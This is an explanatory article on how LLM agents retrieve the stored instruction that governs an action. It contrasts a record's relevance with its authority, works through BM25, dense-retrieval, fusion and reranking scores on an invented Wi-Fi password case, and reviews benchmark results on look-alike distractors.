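# How LLM agents retrieve the instruction that governs an action

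## What does it mean for an agent to find the instruction that governs an action?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent uses such a model to act in steps. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

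At each step the model works from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take in at once. The window holds the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. Each new session starts with a new window, so to remember a user's wishes across sessions, an agent must save records outside the window, usually in a database or a folder of files, and read them in later sessions. Researchers usually call these records "memories".

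One store can hold very different kinds of records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that carry information across sessions, lists facts about the user, preferences, learned procedures, open tasks, permissions, credentials and text that several people share. An office assistant might hold a refund policy, a user's correction of last week's mistake, a password, a preference for aisle seats, its own note on how it repaired a spreadsheet, and a paragraph copied from a web page. Some of these records are evidence and others are instructions. Ding and colleagues treat a fact as something the agent weighs in its reasoning, and a preference as a standing instruction it applies. But they observe that LLM agents often store skills, facts and logs of past events as the same kind of text entry, with only a tag to tell them apart.

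An agent could load the whole store into its window at every step, but developers avoid this partly because it takes more computation and makes the model less accurate. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, relates every token (a word or part of a word) to every other token, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the pairs. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the way a model becomes less accurate at recalling what is in its window as the window fills. The company finds this gradual decline in all models. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, cites an experiment in which a modest context with targeted retrieval outperformed a very long context on many tasks. It adds that a bigger window cannot keep records across sessions, delete them on request or control who may read them.

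So the agent sends a query, which may be the user's own words or a phrase the model writes, to a retriever, which scores stored records against it. The retriever copies the few highest-scoring records into the context window, and the model reads them and acts. The two standard scoring methods are BM25, which looks for shared words, and dense retrieval, which compares learned numerical representations of the texts. With either method, a rule that ranks below the cut-off never reaches the model, and the model may have no sign that the rule exists.

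A few instructions don't have to be retrieved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads files named CLAUDE.md into its context window at the start and uses search tools to find other files as it needs them. Loading instructions at the start works for a short list of rules but not for months of accumulated corrections, so which corrections the agent follows depends on which ones it retrieves.

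### Relevance and authority

A user asks an assistant, "what's the Wi-Fi password you have saved?" The assistant has two stored records. One contains the old password, and the other is a notice that the password has changed and that the IT department holds the current one. The case comes from *In This Memory Test, Relevance Wasn't Authority*, which describes a five-scenario test by an independent developer who writes as Self-Correcting Systems.

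The old password closely matches the user's request for a saved password, but it no longer works. The agent should instead follow the notice, which contains no password, and send the user to IT. The notice is the *governing instruction*, the record that should determine the agent's action in this case. The old password is a *distractor*, a record that resembles the query or the governing instruction but should not determine the action.

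*Relevance* is how well a record matches the subject of a query, which is what a retriever's score measures. *Authority* is a record's standing to determine an action, and it depends on where the record came from, which people and matters it covers, and whether it still holds. Self-Correcting Systems defines authority as permission to determine the outcome even when another record looks more relevant, as is the case with the notice.

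Researchers have paid less attention to authority than to the other properties of stored records. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for six properties and found authority in 72, the fewest for any of the six, compared with 160 that dealt with whether and how a record can change. They call their collection a scoped map and don't claim it is complete, so these counts show only roughly what researchers have studied.

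Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a related property, *admissibility*, in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*. They call a record relevant if it can answer the question, and admissible if the agent may use it to answer, given who is asking, for what purpose, under which policy and at what time. An admissible record need not govern an action. In the Wi-Fi case, a note on the office router's location would be admissible but would not determine what the agent should do.

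People do not always agree on these properties either. Wang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 207 pairs of records and queries, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.981 on whether a record fell within scope, 0.814 on relevance, 0.670 on whether it was current or superseded, and only 0.083 on whether a policy prohibited its use. The last figure is uncertain because prohibited records were rare in the sample, but it is still a reason to doubt that anyone can reliably judge a record's status from its text.

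### Five kinds of distractor

A record can resemble the right one and still be wrong for the case in several ways:

- It concerns the same subject but gives a different answer. A policy on enrolling new devices matches a question about getting a laptop onto the office network, and it does not settle what to do about the password.
- Another record has superseded it, that is, replaced or cancelled it. In one history that Wang and colleagues audited, a user's departure date is March 7 until a later message confirms the original March 14 flight, and an out-of-office reply needs the later date.
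- The request falls outside its scope, meaning the people, subjects and kinds of action that it covers. A question about what Monica chose at the market matches a note about smoked trout and greens, but the note belongs to a Dr. Marcus Ellison.
- Its source has no standing to decide the matter. A colleague passes on word that somebody has approved sending the donor list to a consultant, and the agent has only the colleague's report of an approval.
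- It means the opposite in almost the same words. "Share the guest password with visitors" and "Do not share the guest password with visitors" differ by two words.

These kinds overlap, and none is a fixed property of a record. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks how the timing of a metformin prescription has changed. The agent needs the outdated schedules to answer. If the patient asked when to take the next dose, the same schedules would be distractors.

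An agent can also hide the fact that a record came from a source with no authority to give it instructions. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests how agents condense raw material into stored records. One failure it scores is an "upgrade", in which the agent records somebody's suggestion or report as an unqualified user decision or standing rule and omits the weak source. A later search then retrieves what looks like a genuine instruction. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a proposed memory design, keeps material from weak sources distinct from genuine instructions by tying each use of a record to a level of authority. Under its rules, the agent may report a claim from a web page but never adopt it as the user's preference.

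Most of these distractors already match, so better matching alone would not remove them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents give stored records too much weight, finds that the retrieved record is usually relevant. The model still has to work out whether that record is an active preference, a soft constraint, a superseded profile or something to leave out of the task.

### Scoring the search

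Two measures recur in this research. *Hit@1* is the share of queries for which the right record ranks first. *Recall@k* is the share of the needed records that appear among the first *k* results:

recall@k = (needed records among the first k) ÷ (all needed records)

Researchers compute recall for each query and then average the results. Suppose a retriever ranks the old Wi-Fi password first and the notice second. Only the notice is needed, so hit@1 and recall@1 are both 0, and recall@2 is 1. The two measures can differ when a query needs several records. The metformin question needs three, so a correct top result gives a hit@1 of 1 but a recall@1 of only one third.

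A perfect recall@2 in the Wi-Fi case means that the model receives both the notice and the old password. Recall does not penalize the retriever for including the old password, which is a distractor. Counting only distractors would also be unfair, since a retriever that returns nothing useful may also return nothing harmful. Wang and colleagues therefore set a recall target first, then count the inadmissible records in the shortest run of top results that reaches it. With full recall as the target, the ranking above reaches it after two records, one of them inadmissible, while a ranking with the notice on top reaches it after one record, with no violation. A retriever that doesn't reach the target within its cut-off counts as having failed, even if it returns no inadmissible records.

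### From the right record to the right action

Retrieving the governing instruction, taking the right action, and taking that action because of the instruction are three different outcomes. Evaluations that measure only one of them can easily be misleading.

In one case from the Wi-Fi developer's test, a user asks about a medication dose before filling a pillbox. The governing record is a policy to check the current prescription label, but BM25 selected a plain note of the dose. The scoring program derives the action from the selected record, and because the note happened to carry a tag that called for verification, the program returned the correct action, "verify first". A similar note without the tag could have led to a wrong action. *I Published an AI Memory Result. Then Real Retrieval Broke Everything*, a companion post by the same developer, explains that an earlier private test had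 not posed this problem because it did not require the agent to find the right record.

An agent can also retrieve the right record and then act wrongly. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it may overlook the record, misread its scope or apply an old strategy where the conditions no longer hold. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must fill in the details of tool calls from stored records, separates failures where the evidence never reached the model from failures where the model had it and did not use it. With stronger memory systems, unused evidence accounted for a substantially larger share of failures, though missed retrieval remained the largest category. An agent that receives a bad record can still act well if it checks the record first. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a benchmark that plants stale records at known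 rates and measures both the drop in task success and whether the agent verifies before acting.

Cause is the hardest of these to establish. When a reader asked Self-Correcting Systems for evidence that the authorised record had triggered a particular tool call, the developer conceded that the test had not logged any. An action that matches a record is weak evidence that the record caused it, because the agent may have planned the action before reading the record.

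Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, tried to recover this link from 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks, with three memory systems in four configurations. An LLM judge compared each delivered record with what the agent could already see. It generally credited a record with an action only if the action drew on something specific that no earlier source had supplied. The agent did not use between 51% and 80% of the relevant records, depending on the system. It acted on 714 records: 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 made no difference, and the judge could not determine the effect of the other 213. Task success was a poor guide to whether a record had helped or harmed. Of the 383 scored runs in which a record helped, 89 failed, and of the 16 in which a record did harm, 5 succeeded. The number of harmful cases is very small, and all the verdicts rest on one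 model's reading of the runs, with no rerun to show what the agent would have done without the record.

*ConMem* (2026) does make that comparison. Its method generates two responses from the same model configuration, one with a given record and one without, and an auditor then judges whether the record materially changed the output. Suppose the agent in the Wi-Fi case sends the user to IT. It may have followed the notice, or it may decline to recite passwords whatever its store contains. To test this, an evaluator removes only the notice and asks again. If the agent now gives out the old password, the notice probably made the difference. If it still sends the user to IT, it probably did not need the notice. A single pair of responses cannot settle the question, because a model's output can vary between runs for unrelated reasons.

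Wang and colleagues applied the same logic to distractors by comparing four models' answers with and without a candidate record in the window, across 16 constructed scenarios. When the record was relevant but inadmissible, one model repeated the target content more often with the record present, by 15.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 31.2). For the other three models, the interval included zero, so this small sample doesn't show whether a distractor in the window affects their answers.

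## How do BM25 and dense embeddings choose a record?

BM25 scores a record by the words it shares with the query. Dense retrieval compares two vectors (lists of numbers) that a trained model produces, one from the query and one from the record. With both methods, software can do most of the work before a query arrives, so an agent can search thousands of records quickly.

### Matching words with BM25

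Stephen Robertson and colleagues at City University in London developed BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching") in the early 1990s, and search software still relies on it. Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, describe Lucene, an open-source library with its own version of BM25, as the usual basis for search applications in industry. Several versions of the formula exist. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), on a retrieval system for students, gives this one for a query Q and a record D:

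score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(q) × [ f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) ] ÷ [ f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ avgdl) ]

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) ÷ (n(q) + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words q in the query. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the record D, |D| is the record's length in words, and avgdl is the average record length in the store. N is the number of records in the store, and n(q) is the number that contain q. The developer chooses the constants k₁ and b.

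BM25 scores a record only on the words it shares with the query. Words such as "never", "unless" and "only" can decide what a rule requires, but they add nothing to its score if they aren't in the query. Word order doesn't affect the score either, so "Email Monica, not Marcus" and "Email Marcus, not Monica" get the same score for every query.

*Inverse document frequency* (IDF) sets the weight of each query word, and rarer words get more weight. In a store of 1,000 records, a word that occurs in one record has an IDF of about 6.5, a word in half of them has 0.69, and a word in all of them has almost 0. The original formula did not add 1 inside the logarithm, so, as Kamphuis and colleagues point out, it gave a negative value to any word that occurred in more than half of the records. In a store of five records, a word in three of them would have lowered the score of each record that contained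 it.

*Term frequency*, f(q, D), raises the score with diminishing returns. If k₁ is 1.2 and the record has average length, one occurrence of a word adds its IDF to the score, two add 1.38 times the IDF, and ten add 1.96 times. The total cannot exceed 2.2 times the IDF, however often the word appears. The rationale is that repetition is evidence that a record is about the word's subject, and once that is nearly certain, further repetition adds little. A higher k₁ makes repetition count for more.

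*Length normalisation* adjusts for a long record having more chances to contain any given word. At b = 0, length has no effect, and at b = 1 the formula corrects for it fully. With b at 0.75, a single match scores 0.71 times the IDF in a record of twice the average length, and 1.26 times the IDF in a record of half the average length. The lower score is fair if the long record is merely wordy, but less fair if it contains more information, such as an instruction that spells out its exceptions.

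The theory behind BM25 does not supply values for k₁ and b. The search engine Elasticsearch sets them to 1.2 and 0.75 by default. In *BM25S*, Lù (2024) compared settings on public test collections, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The average score varied little across settings. It was 39.7 with k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, and 41.1 with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. But switching from the higher values to the lower ones had large effects on some collections. It raised the score from 48.1 to 63.8 on FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check, and lowered it from 49.3 to 40.8 on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument.

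The choice of BM25 formula seems to matter less than the settings, k₁ and b. Kamphuis and colleagues tested eight versions with the same settings on three collections of newspaper articles and found no significant differences. Neither study used short notes like those in an agent's store, so a developer can't assume that settings copied from them will work well there.

Matching also depends on how the software splits text into words. Lù's package splits text at hyphens and drops single characters, so "Wi-Fi" becomes "wi" and "fi", neither of which matches "WiFi" in a record. Optional stemming reduces words to a common root, so "passwords" matches "password". In Lù's tests, stemming raised the average score from 38.4 to 39.7.

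Many systems also discard very common words. This made almost no difference to Lù's averages, but it could matter for instructions. If the discarded words include "not", then "Share the guest password with visitors" and "Do not share the guest password with visitors" differ only by "do".

### Scoring the Wi-Fi case

Recall the user who asks for the saved Wi-Fi password after it has changed. Suppose the agent searches for "Wi-Fi password", and its store holds five records, invented here, of six words each:

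- The office Wi-Fi password is bluebird.
- Wi-Fi credentials have changed; ask IT.
- The user always books aisle seats.
- Refunds need a receipt and approval.
- Spreadsheet totals belong in column F.

As before, the notice should govern. For simplicity, "Wi-Fi" counts as one word here. All the records have average length and no query word occurs twice in any of them, so each matching word adds exactly its IDF to a record's score. "Wi-Fi" occurs in two of the five records, so its IDF is ln 2.4, or about 0.88. "Password" occurs in one, so its IDF is ln 4, or about 1.39. The old password matches both words and scores about 2.26, so it ranks above the notice, which matches only "Wi-Fi" and scores about 0.88.

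The notice ranks lower because it uses the word "credentials" instead of "password". *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness of word matching "vocabulary mismatch", where a query and a document can be close in meaning but share few words.

The notice would still have ranked below the old password record even if it had used the same word. Suppose the notice reads "The Wi-Fi password has changed; IT holds the current one." Both records now contain both query words, but the notice has ten words and the old password record has six. With k₁ at 1.2 and b at 0.75, BM25 scores the old password record 1.84 and the notice 1.47, only because the old password record is shorter.

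### Comparing meanings with dense retrieval

Dense retrieval can connect "credentials" with "password" even though the words differ. A neural network called an encoder converts a text into a vector, usually of several hundred or several thousand numbers. In the standard design that Li and colleagues describe, the encoder produces one vector per token, and a step called pooling reduces these to a single vector by averaging them or keeping one. Encoders built from LLMs often keep the last token's vector, because these models process text from left to right and only that vector can reflect the whole text.

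The encoder processes queries and records separately. Software can therefore compute the records' vectors in advance and encode only the query at search time. It then compares the query's vector **q** with each record's vector **d**, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) ÷ (‖**q**‖ × ‖**d**‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

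Real vectors are too long to print, so this example uses three invented ones with two numbers each: (1, 0) for the query, (0.90, 0.44) for the old password and (0.60, 0.80) for the notice. All three have a length of about 1, so the cosines with the query are about 0.9 for the old password and 0.6 for the notice. The word "credentials" now adds to the notice's score, but the notice still ranks second. A real encoder would produce different numbers and might rank the notice first.

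Nobody assigns a meaning to each position in these vectors. The encoder learns where to place texts from examples, usually by contrastive training. Each example consists of a query, a passage that counts as a right result for it, and several passages that count as wrong, which are often the right passages for other queries. The encoder computes the similarity *s* between the query and every passage, and a formula turns these similarities into a penalty, or loss:

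loss = −ln( exp(s⁺ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s ÷ τ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the right passage, the sum covers all the passages, and τ is a small constant. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.6, two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is then 0.72 and the loss 0.33. The training software adjusts the encoder slightly to reduce the loss, which raises the similarity of the right passage and lowers those of the others. It pushes the 0.5 down about twenty times as hard as the 0.2, because the more similar passage contributes more to the loss. Over many examples, the encoder learns patterns that apply to new texts.

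The training examples therefore determine which texts the encoder places close together. If they pair questions with passages that answer them, the encoder learns to place answers near questions. "The office Wi-Fi password is bluebird" answers the user's question, and it was the right result when somebody saved it. Its text has not changed since, so its vector hasn't either. A developer could add training examples that count outdated answers as wrong, but the encoder would still have to detect from the old record's own words that it is outdated.

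Dense retrieval does not entirely remove the vocabulary problem. Li and colleagues reworded queries in five ways and measured how much worse the results became. Encoders built from LLMs handled misspellings better than older encoders, but replacing words with synonyms still worsened results across model families. An agent's developer can't assume that searching for "credentials" will work as well as searching for "password".

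*Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) defines the last step of such a search as selecting the K documents most similar to the query. By that definition, the search always returns K records if the store has that many, even when none is relevant to the request. Developers can set a minimum score, but this can exclude relevant records. In the Wi-Fi case, a minimum cosine of 0.7 would keep the old password and drop the notice.

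### Combining the two rankings

Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges their results. One way to do this is weighted score fusion, which adds the scores together. BM25 scores can be well above 1 and cosines cannot, so the developer first puts them on a common scale, for example by turning the lowest score in each search into 0 and the highest into 1. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the combined score is then:

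combined score = w × dense score + (1 − w) × BM25 score

On this scale, the old password has a BM25 score of 1 and the notice has 0.39. If the lowest cosine among the five records is 0.1, the old password has a dense score of 1 and the notice has 0.63. With equal weights, their combined scores are 1 and 0.51. Changing *w* can move the notice's combined score anywhere between 0.39 and 0.63, but the old password's stays at 1.

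The other common method, reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), ignores the scores and uses only each record's position in the two rankings:

RRF score = Σ 1 ÷ (60 + rank)

The sum runs over the rankings, and 60 is a conventional constant that keeps a single first place from counting for too much. The old password ranks first in both lists and gets 2/61, about 0.0328, while the notice ranks second in both and gets 2/62, about 0.0323. No choice of constant would reverse this order, because a record that ranks higher in both lists gets the larger fraction from each. Neither kind of fusion can correct an error that both methods make.

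Fusion sometimes helps when the methods disagree. If dense retrieval ranked the notice first and the old password second, the two records would tie under RRF because each would have one first place and one second place. If dense retrieval instead ranked the old password third, the notice would win by 0.0325 to 0.0323.

### Reading the query and the record together

A reranker reorders the best candidates from a first search. Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, use one in an agent that answers questions about digital models of buildings. To write code, the agent searches the documentation of a software library. The search combines three rankings by RRF, and the reranker then reorders the top results. BM25 produces the first ranking, and dense retrieval over the documentation produces the second. For the third, an LLM has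 written several questions in advance that each piece of documentation would answer, and the software compares the agent's query with those questions.

Writing questions for each record in advance could make the Wi-Fi notice easier to retrieve. An LLM might attach "What is the Wi-Fi password?" to the notice, which would then closely match the user's request. But the LLM would probably attach the same question to the record with the old password, so that record would match closely too.

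Hellin and colleagues rerank candidates with a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads the query and one candidate as a single input and produces a relevance score. In dense retrieval, the encoder compresses each record into a vector before the query is available, so some details get lost. A cross-encoder can relate every word of the query to every word of the record. For the earlier question about what Monica chose at the market, it could in principle give the note about Dr. Marcus Ellison's smoked trout a low score because the names conflict.

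Reranking takes more computation because the model must run once per candidate for every query. Reranking a full store of 10,000 records would take 10,000 runs per query, while reranking the top 20 takes 20. Developers therefore apply rerankers to a short list produced by a first search, and the reranker cannot recover a record that the first search left out.

A cross-encoder also scores each candidate separately, so when it scores "The office Wi-Fi password is bluebird" against the user's query, nothing in its input shows that the credentials have changed. If the first search found both records, an LLM that received them in one prompt could detect the conflict.

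Hellin and colleagues report that documentation search improved a weaker model's results by 4.9 percentage points and made almost no difference to a stronger model's. They tested the search as a whole, so these figures do not show how much the fusion or the reranker contributed.

### Authorship, validity and scope

None of these formulas has a term for who wrote a record, whether it is still valid, or which people and subjects it covers. BM25 uses word counts and record lengths, while dense retrieval and cross-encoders use text. A record's source, validity or scope can affect its score only if someone has written that information into the text or stored it in a separate field that the search software uses.

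Adding such information to the text may change the ranking very little. Suppose somebody adds "Superseded 3 May" to the old password. The query contains none of those words, so for BM25 the label only lengthens the record from six words to nine. With the same k₁ and b as before, the record's score falls from 2.26 to 1.97, and the notice's rises from 0.88 to 0.91. The label would also change the old password's vector, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the vector would move away from the query. The label is still worth adding, because a model that receives the record can read it.

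Without a date, even a careful reader could not be sure which record to follow, because the wording of the two records fits either order of events. If somebody saved "bluebird" after the credentials changed, it is the current password and the notice is out of date.

A developer can store the author, date and scope in separate fields and use them to exclude records before ranking or to adjust their scores. The theory behind BM25 allows extra terms in the score, such as the age of a file, but assumes that their values do not depend on the query. A record's authority does depend on the query, because an instruction governs some requests and not others. If the developer gives every record from the IT department a bonus of 1.4 points, the Wi-Fi notice scores 2.28 and ranks above the old password. But a search for "receipt" now also returns the Wi-Fi notice first, with 1.40 points, ahead of the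 refund rule, with 1.39.

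## Which method does better when the distractors look alike?

Many retrieval tests are too easy to show which method does better when the distractors look alike. Their queries often share a name with the right record and few others, so BM25 can find the record from the name alone. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026) prevents this by giving every competing record the same name. Deng, an independent researcher, also built Engram, the memory system used in the test. When the paper appeared, Deng had not repeated the test on any other system.

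### Sixteen records about the same person

Deng's store contains K records of the same kind for each of 32 invented entities, where K is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. For example, the records for an entity called Alice might include "Alice uses git for tool", "Alice uses docker for tool" and "Alice uses postgres for tool". For each query, one record is right and the others are distractors.

A question about which tool Alice uses shares the same words with all her records, so BM25 can't distinguish between them. With K records, it should rank the right one first in 1/K of queries, which gives a hit@1 of 0.5 with two records and 0.0625 with sixteen. Deng then adds dense retrieval to BM25 by weighted score fusion and measures how much hit@1 rises, so the results don't show how dense retrieval would do alone.

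Three encoders took part. The simplest has no training: it counts three-letter sequences in the text and packs the counts into 256 numbers. MiniLM is a small trained encoder with 384 numbers per vector, and BGE-large is a bigger one with 1,024. With sixteen records per entity, they produced these results:

| Question about | Three-letter gain | MiniLM gain | MiniLM hit@1 | BGE-large gain | BGE-large hit@1 |
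|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a service | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.166 | 0.135 | 0.197 |
| a tool | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.131 | 0.057 | 0.103 |
| a preference | no clear gain | 0.122 | 0.184 | 0.137 | 0.199 |
| a project | no clear gain | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| a technical choice | no clear gain | 0.123 | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.105 |

Each row is based on 512 queries. Deng reports MiniLM's gain here only for services. The other four gains are MiniLM's score minus the BM25 score implied by the BGE-large columns, which ranges from 0.045 to 0.062.

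Dense retrieval clearly helps, but the results are still poor. The best score in the table is 0.199, so the top result is wrong about four times in five. Scores are higher with fewer distractors. BGE-large reaches 0.453 for projects with four records per entity, where chance is 0.25.

### What the encoders had to go on

It is hard to see how any method could beat chance on this test. If the query is "what does Alice use for tool?", nothing in it favours git over docker. The sample queries in an appendix, such as "what tool does Alice use?", contain no clue either.

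Deng ran 512 queries, one for each of the sixteen records for each of 32 entities. If the sixteen queries about Alice were identical, they would all produce the same ranking. The top record would be right for only one of them, so hit@1 would be exactly 0.0625 with any encoder. The encoders scored higher than that, so the actual queries must have contained something that pointed to one record.

BM25 did not rise above chance, so the clue was probably not a whole word from the right answer, which BM25 would have matched. It may have been a paraphrase. For services and tools, it may also have shared some letters with the answer, which would explain why the three-letter encoder improved only there. Deng's *Engram* repository includes the test scripts and 386 result files, so a reader could check this by generating the queries.

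So far, the gains show that encoders can pick up a hint that BM25 misses, but not how strong the hint must be. If the query contained no hint, every method would perform at chance. When the store holds sixteen answers to "what does Alice use?", the agent needs a better query or information about which answer is current.

### A bigger encoder is not always better

BGE-large beat MiniLM on projects at every K from 2 to 16, by 8 to 14 percentage points. It did worse on technical choices, by 11.7 points with eight records per entity and 6.2 with sixteen, and slightly worse on tools. Deng suggests, as one possible reading, that BGE-large's training rewards matching paraphrases and gives less weight to exact words such as product names.

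Deng concludes more broadly that larger encoders help with open-ended "intent" questions and hurt with questions whose answers come from a short fixed list. The evidence is thin. In the methods section, Deng classes technical choices, preferences and projects as intent questions, but a later appendix lists technical choices in the fixed-list group. Under the original classification, the larger encoder helped with one intent type, hurt another and made no clear difference to the third. Deng alone assigned the labels and acknowledges that another person might put the technical questions in a different group.

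The comparison between encoders may also mix two weights for dense retrieval, since the methods section gives 0.5 but the appendix on BGE-large gives 0.3. This suggests to a developer that encoder size is a poor guide, and that a trial on the agent's own records is more useful.

Rewording the stored records did less damage than one might expect. Deng rewrote the tool facts using at least four sentence patterns. With sixteen records per entity, the three-letter encoder's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, while MiniLM still gained 0.096.

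### Why closeness fails among near-copies

"Alice uses git for tool" and "Alice uses docker for tool" have the same subject, the same structure and answers from the same field, so their vectors will usually lie close together. The query's vector lies near the whole group, and the sentences' cosine similarities to the query can differ so little that their ranking may have nothing to do with what the user needs.

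Deng also tested distractors that reuse a word in another sense. In a store of 5,000 records, "Alice works at Apple" competed with eight records like "Alice ate an apple at lunch". Over 1,500 queries, Engram's default hybrid search ranked the right record first only 7.7% of the time, but in the top ten 59.6% of the time, so a reranker given those ten would often have had the right record to choose from.

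An agent can retrieve a poor selection of records despite high similarity, even when it still completes its tasks. In an experiment with simulated household tasks, synthetic distractors made up 75% of the records an agent saved. When the agent kept every record, the share of useful records among the top five fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. The mean similarity was 0.87, the highest of any store in the experiment, because the distractors recorded failed attempts that closely resembled the task at hand.

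Keeping only the 50 newest records made matters worse, reducing the useful share to 3.8%. Another policy scored each record on features such as past success, age and redundancy, and deleted the lowest scorers. It kept the useful share almost steady at 16.6%, and the agent completed 97 of 100 tasks. The policy worked by using information that a similarity score leaves out, such as whether the recorded attempt had succeeded.

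### Long chat histories

Invented sentences built from one template are unlike most of what an agent stores. LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories, is closer to ordinary use. Each question comes with its own history, which in Deng's run averaged 494 records. A search counted as correct if its top result came from a session that contained the answer. All three encoders ran in a hybrid with BM25:

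| Type of question | Questions | Three-letter hit@1 | MiniLM hit@1 | BGE-large hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said in one session | 70 | 0.914 | 0.843 | 0.900 |
| Something the assistant said in one session | 56 | 0.821 | 0.911 | 0.893 |
| A preference | 30 | 0.367 | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Several sessions combined | 133 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 0.887 |
| Dates and order of events | 133 | 0.812 | 0.827 | 0.880 |
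| A fact that changed | 78 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| All questions | 500 | 0.810 | 0.858 | 0.868 |

These scores are far higher than those in the first test, since most records in a chat history are about other subjects. The exception is preferences, where the three-letter hybrid ranked the right session first for 11 of 30 questions and MiniLM for 21. People rarely state a preference in the words that a later question uses. For example, somebody might tell the assistant about a week of hiking and later ask where to go on holiday.

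Deng also tried to close this gap without a trained encoder. RM3, a standard technique, takes the top results of a first BM25 search, picks out their characteristic words and adds them to the query. It did not change hit@1 on any of the 30 preference questions. If the first search returns the wrong sessions, RM3 adds words from those sessions. On questions about what the user had said in one session, RM3 lowered hit@1 by 7.1 points, because the added words diluted queries that BM25 could already answer.

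According to the appendix, the difference between BGE-large and MiniLM is one point. The main text gives it as a gain of 5.8 points for BGE-large, but that is the gain over the three-letter hybrid, which scored 0.810.

Larger differences also call for caution. Deng reports two runs of the three-letter hybrid with the same stated weight on the same 70 questions about what the user said. One run scored 0.914 and the other 0.757. MiniLM scored 0.843, which falls between them, so which method did better depends on the run.

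Deng also sorted LongMemEval questions by how many words they shared with the right record. Adding dense retrieval raised hit@1 by 24 to 32 points for questions with low overlap and made no clear difference for those with high overlap. This result fits the mechanism better than any of the totals above.

Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* that scores from a benchmark with a fixed history do not show whether an agent can still use its evidence after many irrelevant sessions have accumulated. They propose testing the same questions at several memory store sizes.

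### When adding dense retrieval does harm

Deng ran 1,978 questions on LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations, and BM25 alone did better than a hybrid of BM25 and MiniLM. Adding MiniLM lowered hit@1 by 7.2 points on open-domain questions and by 8.7 on adversarial ones, which are meant to draw a system towards a wrong answer. It made no clear difference on the other three question types.

The traps caused little of the adversarial loss, because the top results rarely overlapped with the trap answers. Deng attributes the loss to dense retrieval pushing down records that BM25 had found through a distinctive word. If a user asks about a trombone and only one record mentions a trombone, BM25 ranks that record first. A small encoder may score several records about music as almost equally close to the query, and in a hybrid those scores can lift them above the trombone record.

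With BGE-large, the hybrid beat BM25 by 2.9 to 3.6 points overall, depending on the weight. Most of this gain came from single-fact questions, where the hybrid scored 12.5 points higher. So on this benchmark, whether dense retrieval is worth adding depends on the encoder.

One remedy is to choose the weight separately for each query. If someone who knew the right answers picked the best of five weights every time, the MiniLM hybrid would reach a hit@1 of 0.657, compared with 0.539 for BM25 alone. Deng tried to capture this 11.7-point gain using signals available before the answer is known, such as the gap between BM25's two highest scores and how tightly the candidates cluster, but recovered none of it. A classifier trained on these and other features chose BM25 almost every time, because BM25 did at least as well on 1,801 of the 1,978 questions.

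BM25's top scores can be close together because the query lacks useful words, in which case dense retrieval could help, or because the candidates are near-copies, in which case it probably won't. The scores look the same either way. Some of the 11.7 points may also be luck, because trying five rankings and keeping the best will produce some right answers by chance.

### A trade between combined facts and changed facts

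Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *MEMTIER*, report a different tradeoff. Their memory system first selects promising sessions, then uses BM25 to score the records inside them. On 100 LongMemEval questions, they replaced BM25 in the first stage with a hybrid that merges rankings from BM25 and a small encoder by reciprocal rank fusion. A language model answered each question from the retrieved text, and software compared its answer with the correct one.

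Accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.39 overall. It rose from 0.115 to 0.192 on questions that combine several sessions, but fell from 0.500 to 0.375 on questions about facts that had changed. Sidik and Rokach explain that BM25 misses related sessions that use different words, but is more precise when the answer is an exact fact.

The explanation is plausible, but there are too few questions to support it. The fractions correspond to 26 combined-session questions and 16 about changed facts, so the results changed by only two questions in each direction. Sidik and Rokach also report identical recall for BM25, dense and hybrid search, and say that all three selected the same sessions. If so, changing the first-stage method did not improve the selection. They credit the gains to dense retrieval within sessions, although they describe that stage as BM25. In Deng's larger set of 78 changed-fact questions,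 neither trained encoder did worse than the three-letter encoder.

The same paper has stronger evidence that retrieval matters. When Sidik and Rokach gave the model the right sessions directly, accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.55. For 96% of combined-session questions, the top two records did not contain the answer.

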